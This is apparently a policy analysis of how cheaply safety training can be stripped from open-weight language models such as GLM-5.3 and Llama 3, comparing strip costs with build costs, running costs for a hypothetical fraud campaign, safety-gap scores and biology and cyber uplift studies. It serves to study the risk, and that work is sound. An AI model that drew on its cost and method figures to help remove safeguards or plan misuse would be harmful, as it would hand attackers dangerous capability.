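Woodward also told Stokel-Walker that free copies are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He acknowledged that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but distinguished this from making stripped models available to everyone. A takedown mainly affects ordinary users, who cannot strip a model themselves. They are by far the largest group, so a platform's policy may affect how many people have a stripped model more than a modest rise in the cost of stripping would.

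Free copies can be risky to download. The November scan that Faisal describes found five model pages that hid malicious software or instructions, and they were downloaded 2,428 times in total before the platform disabled them. The largest campaign used two models that its uploader advertised as uncensored. Five pages out of 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, and most stripped copies are presumably what their uploaders say they are. But anyone who downloads one has to trust a stranger's file, and checking it properly takes some of the expertise that downloading was supposed to make unnecessary.

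### The bill for running the model

Copying spreads the cost of stripping over every user, but each user still needs a computer that can run the model. An ordinary laptop can run a small model but not GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. Nvidia offers a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely and needs about 464 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to overfeed.news. One of the best graphics cards for gaming has 32 gigabytes, so a user would need fifteen of them to run the compressed version. Downloading 464 gigabytes would take about ten hours on a connection of 100 megabits per second.

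Nvidia ran the compressed version on two of its high-end workstations, each with one large GPU. Handling sixteen requests at once, they produced about 608 tokens per second in total, or 38 per request, which is faster than most people can read. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385. That is more capacity than one person could use, but running hundreds of conversations at once would take many more machines.

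At the higher speed, the hypothetical billion-token fraud campaign would keep both workstations busy for 19 days, or about 910 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures, the campaign would cost about $1,800. That is probably too low, because chips with this much memory tend to rent for more than average. Commercial prices suggest a similar order of magnitude. On November 14, 2026, Z.ai raised its price for GLM-5.3's output on one marketplace from $1.40 to $3.60 per million tokens, or from $1,400 to $3,600 per billion. Those prices are for the company's own version of the model, with whatever safeguards it has, and a price that can more than double in a day is an imprecise guide to the underlying cost. But someone running a stripped copy would need similar hardware and electricity, and probably could not use them as efficiently.

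For a large campaign, running the model can cost about as much as stripping it did, and the operator has to pay to run it again for the next campaign. A single task costs much less. Vonk describes an Anthropic test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 spent eight hours turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the computing would have cost $20.40. Some attempts fail, and an attacker has to pay for those too.

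Attackers can also save money by using a smaller model. On the day of the price rise, Z.ai charged about 7.8 cents per million output tokens for the smaller model, or $78 per billion. That was about a forty-sixth of the full model's price.

The hardware can be rented instead of bought. Vonk observes that access to this level of cyber ability used to depend on admission to a program for vetted defenders and now depends on paying to rent hardware. Two suitable chips would cost $16 for four hours at $2 per GPU-hour, or $80 at $10 per GPU-hour.

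## How has the ratio moved since 2022?

The ratio of build cost to strip cost was in the thousands or tens of thousands for Meta's open models in 2023, and in the millions in 2024. For GLM-5.3 in 2026, it was probably back in the thousands or tens of thousands. These ratios use the developers' original costs. Building an equally capable model from scratch gets several times cheaper each year, so the ratio for a model that is already public can shrink if it uses the replacement cost, even while the ratio based on the original cost grows.

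### The Badllama series

The best-known estimates of how the computing needed to strip a model's safeguards has changed over time come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, puts it at hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Volkov estimates that Meta needed more than 116 GPU-years to train Llama-65B, an early model with 65 billion weights. Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, and each GPU processed about 380 tokens per second, which works out to 1.02 million GPU-hours.

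The ratio was about 5,000 in 2022, based on 200 GPU-hours to strip a model's safeguards, and 10,000 to 100,000 in 2023, based on tens of hours. In 2024 Volkov stripped the safeguards from Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, in 45 minutes on one chip, for a ratio of about 1.4 million. On these numbers, the ratio rose more than 250-fold in two years.

The series begins in 2023, not 2022, with an estimate based on ordinary fine-tuning rather than a measurement of stripping. Volkov took it from a project that taught the smallest Llama model, with 7 billion weights, to follow instructions. That took 24 GPU-hours, and Volkov multiplied by 65/7 to get about 223 GPU-hours for the largest model. The small model had no safety training to remove, and the project did not train the large one. An ordinary fine-tuning run may still be a fair guess at how much compute stripping would have taken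 at the time. The 2023 figure comes from a private communication, so readers cannot check it.

The series is also meant to compare models of similar ability, whatever their size. Llama-65B and Llama 3 8B score about the same on a test of general knowledge, and "minutes in 2024" refers to Llama 3 8B, which Volkov stripped in five minutes. Part of the fall in strip cost therefore comes from developers fitting the same ability into an eighth of the weights. Between models of similar size, stripping time still fell nearly 300-fold, from 24 hours to five minutes.

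### Using the same model on both sides

The 2024 ratio of 1.4 million compares the cost of building one model with the cost of stripping a different one. According to Meta's documentation for Llama 3, training took 6.4 million GPU-hours for the 70B model and 1.3 million for the 8B model. Stripping their safeguards took 45 minutes and five minutes respectively, which gives ratios of about 8.5 million for the 70B model and 15.6 million for the 8B model.

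Those GPU-hours are not directly comparable, because Meta trained on Nvidia's H100 chips and Volkov used an older A100, whose peak speed is about a third of the H100's. Adjusting for this would raise the 70B model's ratio to roughly 25 million. The ratio is lower in dollars. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's training run cost $12.8 million, and Volkov says stripping the model cost less than $2.50, so the ratio is at least 5.1 million. The same calculation for the 8B model gives at least 5.2 million. All of these methods put the ratio in the millions, but giving a more exact figure would be unwise.

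Llama 3 8B took more GPU-hours to train than Llama-65B, and on faster chips. Meta trained it on far more text, presumably because a small model is cheaper to run. A new model can therefore match a much larger, older one without being cheaper to build.

Lermen and colleagues provide a better figure for 2023. They stripped the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for under $200. Meta trained that model on about two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. At the chip speeds and rents that Denain and Wu assume, this would cost between $1.0 million and $4.7 million, so the ratio was at least 5,000 to 24,000. The ratio still jumps to millions in 2024 without the weakest points in Volkov's series. Most of that jump came from cheaper stripping, which fell in price from just under $200 to just under $2.50, while the cost of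 building a 70B model rose perhaps three- to thirteenfold.

Volkov's figure of 45 minutes covers one successful run by a group publishing its third paper on the subject. If the group had needed a hundred runs of that length to get one that worked, the total would be 75 hours and the ratio would be about 85,000.

### What happened after 2024

Volkov wrote that a further two- to tenfold fall in the cost of stripping safeguards "should be possible in 2025". Newer techniques in the same paper had already achieved some of this, cutting the time from five minutes to one for the 8B model and from 45 minutes to 30 for the 70B model. But there seems to be no published 2025 figure for a comparable model, so the forecast remains untested.

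The 2026 figures for GLM-5.3 are far higher. Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 GPU-hours and thought an experienced team would need 600, and even 600 is 800 times Volkov's 45 minutes. The forecast could still be right, because GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many weights and a different team did the work to its own standard. But a falling cost for models of a given size can't be used to predict the cost for whichever open model is currently the best.

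The ratio for GLM-5.3 depends on an estimate of what Z.ai spent. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. If Z.ai used the same number for GLM-5.3, which uses 40 billion weights per token, pretraining took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds Denain and Wu assume, that is 6.4 million to 14.8 million GPU-hours, or about $13 million to $30 million at $2 an hour. The ratio is then 2,900 to 6,700 for Anthropic's first attempt and roughly 11,000 to 25,000 for an experienced team.

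The estimate of Z.ai's spending leaves out post-training and uses a token count from another company's model, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Z.ai's accounts suggest that the order of magnitude is right. Denain and Wu report that the company spent $216 million on computing for research and development between mid-2024 and mid-2025. They estimate that about $27 million of this went to the final training runs of all the models it released over roughly a year. The $216 million covers computing services bought from other companies but not Z.ai's own machines.

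| Year | Model | Build figure | Strip figure | Ratio | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2022" | Llama-65B | 1.02 million GPU-hours | More than 200 GPU-hours | At most 5,000 | Poor: strip figure scaled up from a 2023 run that stripped nothing |
| 2023 | Llama-65B (build), Llama 2 13B (strip) | 1.02 million GPU-hours | Tens of GPU-hours | 10,000–100,000 | Poor: different models, private communication |
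| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | $1.0–4.7 million | Under $200 | At least 5,000–24,000 | Fair: measured strip cost, calculated build cost |
| 2024 | Llama-65B (build), Llama 3 70B (strip) | 1.02 million GPU-hours | 45 minutes | 1.4 million | Poor: different models |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 6.4 million GPU-hours | 45 minutes | 8.5 million | Good for a single run; different chips; omits the search |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 million GPU-hours | 5 minutes | 15.6 million | Good for a single run; different chips; omits the search |
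| 2026 | GLM-5.3, first attempt | 6.4–14.8 million GPU-hours | 2,200 GPU-hours | 2,900–6,700 | Mixed: measured strip cost, assumed training data |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3, experienced team | 6.4–14.8 million GPU-hours | 600 GPU-hours | 11,000–25,000 | Weak: both figures estimated |

The cost of Anthropic's first attempt includes working out what to do, and the cost of Volkov's run does not, so the table doesn't show that the ratio peaked in 2024. It also doesn't support the idea that the ratio rises by a steady factor each year.

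### The rising cost of the largest training runs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, found that the cost of training leading models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest runs to exceed $1 billion by 2027. Their full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), puts the growth at 2.4-fold a year, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9, based on energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run uses up. Using cloud rental prices instead gives a similar rate of 2.5-fold.

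More recent figures are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in training compute at fivefold. The difference is about what cheaper chips would produce, since a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and five divided by 1.49 is 3.4.

The cost of the single most expensive run has grown more slowly. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the record in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced a 65-fold rise. Missing data may explain part of the gap, since nobody can estimate the cost of a model whose developer discloses nothing. New flagship models also don't always cost more than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *AI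 software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, based on 246 million GPU-hours at about $2 each. The number of hours is uncertain because it depends largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The estimate covers only hardware and power, not salaries or earlier experiments. Grok 4's weights are private, so stripping its safeguards has no cost in the usual sense. If someone published the weights and stripping cost $4,400, as it did for GLM-5.3, the ratio of training cost to stripping cost would be about 110,000.

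Company-wide spending is much larger, but it covers more than building models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and much of that presumably went to answering customers' requests.

### Open models have followed a different path

Open-weight models have cost far less to build than the most expensive closed ones, and their build costs have not risen steadily. Willison notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier, took 30.8 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, Meta's run comes to $62 million. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Almost the entire difference in GPU-hours arises because Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, while DeepSeek's uses only 37 billion.

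DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data. Pretraining on 33 trillion tokens of text works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure for V3 but only slightly more than a quarter of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, from two years earlier. This estimate leaves out post-training, failed runs and the extra computation that very long documents require.

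Other developers publish less relevant information. When Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said that its new design delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. One cannot calculate the cost of training from this efficiency figure.

A larger build cost doesn't necessarily mean a larger ratio. The number of weights cancels out of the compute ratio, so the ratio rises when models are trained on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year and training compute about fivefold. If stripping always took the same number of tokens, the compute ratio would rise 2.5-fold a year rather than fivefold. Between Llama-65B and V4-Pro, the amount of training text grew 24-fold.

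### How fast is the replacement cost falling?

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls when developers find better algorithms, prepare better data or buy cheaper chips. Researchers usually study the first two together, by measuring how much the training compute needed for a given test score falls each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, warns that if the fall continues, rules that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips will eventually stop working, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer GPU.

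Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why estimates of the yearly rate of improvement differ so much. The simplest method is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to them. Few models have both known training compute and a comparable score, so each line may depend on a handful of points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a case where careless use of its data would imply an improvement of 5¹² per year, or about 244 million-fold. One more elaborate statistical model assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time, and a critic argued that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

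The essay's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI found 16-fold or 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results, and expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

One reader of MIRI's essay objected that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any model that came next was bound to look efficient by comparison. This effect can be strong. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B, was broadly as capable, and took an eleventh of the GPU-hours. If that rate continued for a year, the reduction would be more than 300-fold.

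The objection is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as the general pace of research, but it matters less for the cost ratio. The replacement cost of Llama 3.1 405B fell elevenfold in five months, whether because DeepSeek was clever or because Meta had been wasteful. The replacement cost of an efficiently trained model will fall more slowly.

Direct comparisons give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates how much compute the older GPT models would have needed for the same score, and gets an efficiency improvement of two- to fivefold a year. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, trained a replacement for GPT-2 in three hours on eight chips, whereas OpenAI had used 32 chips for a week. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold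 a year, including the gains from better hardware.

At tenfold a year, the compute needed to train GPT-2 should have fallen ten-million-fold in seven years. GPT-2 is tiny, though, and some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

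The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for large models is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If it is roughly right, past rates may overstate how quickly today's models will become cheap to replace, because models from 2024 or later already benefit from both changes and those savings can't be repeated. However, Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent progress has come from better training data, which these experiments did not examine.

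### What distillation adds

Some of that better data comes from stronger models, through distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. Savings that large are probably not typical for broad ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can cut a developer's compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

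Distilling DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, into an existing smaller model takes only about four billion tokens. But the smaller the distilled model, the less of R1's ability it keeps. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. Developers of closed models can also reserve their best models for selected customers.

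Distillation complicates the definition of replacement cost. Distilling from a closed model through its paid service counts as a replacement, but distilling from the released model does not, because without the release there would be nothing to copy. The four billion tokens cover only the last step, since someone else had already paid to pretrain the smaller models in that experiment.

The price of using a model doesn't measure any of these savings. That price falls five- to tenfold a year, but *The Price of Progress* attributes only about threefold to better algorithms, after allowing for hardware prices and competition. Usage prices can also differ widely from training costs, as they do for DeepSeek's two V4 models. The smaller Flash model used about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, estimated from their active weights and training text, but its output costs about a twelfth as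 much. The Decoder lists the prices as $0.28 and $3.48 per million tokens.

### The two ratios can move in opposite directions

When Llama 3 70B came out in April 2024, building it had cost about 8.5 million times as much as stripping its safeguards. If stripping them now takes a tenth of the compute, as in the most optimistic version of Volkov's forecast, the ratio has risen to about 85 million, since Meta's original build cost is fixed.

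Epoch AI's best guess is that training an equally capable model becomes ten times cheaper each year, which would make it about 316 times cheaper over the two and a half years to late 2026. The ratio of replacement cost to stripping cost would then have fallen to about 270,000, even though stripping also became cheaper. If training costs halved each year instead, the ratio would have risen to 15 million, and if they fell 50-fold each year, it would have fallen to about 4,800. Cheaper chips don't affect these results because they reduce both costs by the same proportion.

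For a model that is already public, the ratio of building cost to stripping cost is very unlikely to fall, because the building cost is fixed and cheap stripping methods remain known once people find them. How quickly the ratio rises is much less certain, since no one seems to have repeatedly measured the cost of stripping the same model over several years.

Replacement costs are also almost certainly falling, because estimates from quite different methods agree on the direction, but the rate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. The ratio of stripping cost to replacement cost falls only if stripping an existing model gets cheaper faster than training an equivalent one. That probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the cost of stripping a 70B model fell by a factor of around 80, more than most estimates of how much training costs fall in a year. Since then training costs have probably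 fallen faster, but this assumes that stripping costs have not collapsed again, and the evidence for that is thin.

The trend from one leading open model to the next is the least certain. It depends on how much text the developer trained the model on, how hard the new model is to work with, and how much of the search the analyst counts. GLM-5.3 is the only recent model for which the price of stripping the safeguards is known.

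## How much harmful capability does stripping release?

Stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, but the harmful capability an attacker gains depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

### Compliance, knowledge and skill

An attacker who alters an open-weight model may want it to comply with harmful requests, provide dangerous knowledge it already has, or gain new dangerous skills.

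Making a model comply with harmful requests takes little compute because stripping only has to undo its safety training, not teach it biology or programming. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, as Casper and colleagues note, so a stripped model can use that knowledge without further training. But if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, restoring that knowledge often takes much more compute than undoing safety training, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

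Teaching a model a new skill may be expensive, because the attacker has to supply whatever the model lacks. That can take material from people who know the subject and far more computing. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model better at biology, they noted that assembling some of the training material probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice who wants a model's help because they lack that expertise would therefore struggle to teach it.

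### The safety gap

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has tried to measure how much dangerous ability a model's refusals hold back. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. Ideally, they would ask both versions realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

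Instead, they multiplied two substitute measures to get a score between 0 and 1. The first is accuracy on a multiple-choice test about biology, chemistry and computer security. Its questions are mostly harmless but require knowledge close to the hazardous kind, so models rarely refuse them. The second is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model complies with. A model scores 0 if it refuses all of these requests or gets every test question wrong.

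For the smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with 1 billion weights, accuracy on the biology questions was 0.57. The intact model complied with 2% of dangerous biology requests, so its score was 0.57 × 0.02, or about 0.01. After Dombrowski and colleagues stripped it by fine-tuning, accuracy was still 0.57 but compliance was 58%, for a score of 0.33. The gap is 0.32. The same calculation for five sizes gives:

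| Llama 3 model | Accuracy after stripping | Compliance, intact | Compliance, stripped | Score, intact | Score, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.57 | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 0.67 | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 0.73 | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | 0.82 | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 0.85 | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

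Stripping hardly changed accuracy at any model size. The gap between the intact and stripped scores doubled from the smallest model to the largest, mainly because larger models have more knowledge. Refusals keep their intact scores low, so the extra knowledge raises scores only after stripping. Knowledge accounts for only a little more than half of the rise in the stripped score. The rest comes from compliance, which was 58% for the smallest stripped model and 80% for the largest. That difference may partly reflect how well the stripping worked on each model.

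The 70B model is an exception. Its gap is smaller than the 8B model's because it already complied with 18% of dangerous biology requests when Meta released it. Version 3.1 of the 70B model complied with 39%, and its gap was only 0.34. An attacker would still get more harmful capability from either 70B version than from the 8B model. Alibaba's smallest Qwen2.5 model complied with 74% of the requests before anyone altered it. Fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate, so its gap was about −0.15.

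A developer could therefore get a gap of zero by skipping safety training. The gap measures how much danger a test of the intact model would miss, which is what Dombrowski and colleagues mainly wanted to expose. The score after stripping is a better measure of what a release gives an attacker.

That score is rough. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score 0.25 by guessing. Correcting for guesswork lowers the 1B model's stripped score from 0.33 to 0.25 and the 405B model's from 0.68 to 0.64, which widens the gap between them. Multiplying also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions.

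Multiple-choice tests also don't measure damage to longer answers. On harmless trivia questions, fine-tuning lowered the 1B model's quality rating from 0.80 to 0.58, but lowered the 405B model's only from 0.97 to 0.92. The 1B model was therefore probably even less useful to an attacker than its multiple-choice score suggests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues measured models' existing knowledge, and Wallace and colleagues also tried to add to it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, they trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

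The biology results varied by task. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it refused, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The altered model did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On one such test, no model reached the median expert's score of 42%, even after extra training aimed at this weakness.

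The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. For biology, High means that a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", or help they could not otherwise get, toward creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model.

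The extra training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a complete attack from start to finish, every version of the model and o3 scored zero unless given hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker might manage that many in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

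The difference between biology and cybersecurity supports separating a model's willingness to comply from its skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the released model had never refused those tasks and seldom found anything useful online. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and a few hundred practice puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

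They did not publish what the work cost, only the seven-figure computing budget they assumed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. That is only 4.2 times what an attacker would spend on a $1 million effort to add skill, and a $5 million effort would cost more than the original run. These comparisons are rough because the attacker's budget is an assumption and the build cost leaves out earlier research, but the ratios are still far below the thousands or millions for stripping alone.

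OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below High in both fields. It also compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already get. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing and were competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and this contributed to the decision to release the model.

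OpenAI was assessing its own product, which is a weakness, but it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The other open models in the comparison were not given the same harmful training as gpt-oss, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little harmful capability, but it leaves open how dangerous the other models could have become with the same training.

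Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Even if each developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the risk can become high over a series of releases.

### Open models since then

The cyber results are already out of date. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model (UK AISI / CAISI (2026), *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). They found that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when directed to and given initial access (reported in The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. Still, a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of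 OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The tests differ, so we can't tell from them exactly how much open models improved.

Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models, scoring 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models achieved full exploits, meaning working attacks that take complete control of the target program, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. By September, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.2's successor could build complete attacks. A developer comparing its new model with the best open one would have had a quite different baseline in September than in July.

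Closed models lead open ones in cyber ability by less time than they used to. The lead was six to ten months through most of 2025, and AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026 after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, the kind of task on which the altered gpt-oss fell short. If open models stay only months behind, stripping one will soon give access to that ability too.

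At least one developer has responded by reducing the ability itself. Moonshot says it measured its model's skill at writing working exploits and lowered it before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the reduction holds, stripping the model's refusals will release less harmful capability. But outsiders could not check the company's figures when it announced them in October, and an attacker might be able to train the skill back in.

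### Do test scores mean real help?

A model can answer questions about laboratory work without enabling anyone to do it. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how usually acquired at the bench, and someone following written advice may fail at steps the advice doesn't explain. If they do, a high score on such questions after stripping overstates what an attacker gains.

The best evidence for this objection is a randomized trial that the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with the companies' safety filters off,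 and the other half could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a sizable effect in either direction. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI models of that time probably helped somewhat, but a large benefit is unlikely.

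*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. All the tasks were on a computer, so the study shows that untrained people can get good answers from a model, but not whether they could act on them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices did not get all the help the models could give.

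A reanalysis of the Active Site trial offers a partial explanation for the difference. In one task, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a list and join them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 finished, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) read the participants' notebooks and found that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% out of 56.

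The AI models often gave wrong advice in the transcripts. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and they expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That is plausible but untested. The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. SecureBio staff took part in both the reanalysis and Zhang and colleagues' study, so the two are not fully independent.

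These studies estimate how much AI helps people who already have the internet. The harm from stripping depends on how much more a model helps once it stops refusing, and none of the studies compared a stripped model with an intact one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. If intact models already provide that much, stripping releases less harmful capability than the safety gap implies.

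The objection is weaker in cybersecurity. A hacking test can leave out defenders and other complications, but a real attack also takes place on a computer and requires no laboratory skills. A stripped model's test scores are therefore a better guide to how much it would help with real cyberattacks than with biological weapons.

### Reading the ratio alongside capability

The cost ratio doesn't measure how much harmful capability stripping releases. Llama 3 8B has a ratio of about 15.6 million, hundreds or thousands of times higher than the estimates of 2,900 to 25,000 for GLM-5.3, but it is a small model from 2024. Stripping it costs pennies and produces a compliant assistant with modest abilities, which may add little to what a search engine offers. Stripping GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars and produces a model that can build complete cyberattacks, a capability that until recently only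 the most advanced developers had.

If two models have the same ratio of build cost to strip cost, the stronger one gives an attacker more. The ratio is informative only with a measurement of what the stripped model can do in each field. It also needs a date, because what counts as a strong open model changes within months. If an attacker would also have to add new skills, that work needs a separate cost estimate, which may be closer to the build cost than to the strip cost.

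## Can developers make stripping as costly as building?

No developer has yet come close to making stripping as costly as building. In the longest published test, a safeguard withstood extra training equal to about 0.055% of the training that built the model, and most safeguards fail much sooner. Some researchers have tried to harden a finished model so that further training doesn't easily undo its safeguards. Others have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that a stripped copy can provide less of it.

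### What a ratio of one would require

When the two costs are equal, an attacker saves nothing by altering a released model instead of training a new one. For data, Henderson and colleagues measure the saving as the difference between two scores. They give the released model and an untrained network with random weights the same number of examples of the harmful task, then find the best score each can reach with the same amount of searching. If the released model scores no higher than the untrained one, its pretraining has not helped the attacker. For compute, they compare how much each needs to reach the same score.

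A defense would have to make stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards about 11,000 to 25,000 times as expensive for an experienced team to match the cost of building the model.

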